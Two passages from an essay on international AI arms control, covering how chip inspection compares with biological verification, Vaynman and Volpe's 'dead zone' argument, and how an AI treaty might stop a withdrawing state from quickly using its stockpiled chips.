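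Chips are in some ways easier to inspect than germs, because a large AI project needs thousands of chips, whereas a biologist can grow a pathogen from a single vial. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons need special equipment that inspectors can recognise, but military and civilian AI run on the same machines, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe would rather have leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example by giving it distinct hardware. Their objection is most serious for rules about military use. Inspectors enforcing a limit on all large training runs would not need to tell a weapon from a chatbot, though they would still see the secrets.

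The nuclear treaty's weakest feature may be that a member can leave on three months' notice and keep what it has built. North Korea took almost four years after leaving to test a bomb, which gave other countries time to respond, even if they used it badly. A country that left an AI agreement with a million H100s could perform 10^27 operations, the highest threshold in the proposed bans, in a little over three weeks with the chips running at half speed. An AI agreement would therefore need to prevent a government that leaves from using the chips, for instance through operating licences that lapse on the day it gives notice. Until the technology for such licences is ready, the other members would have about three weeks to act.
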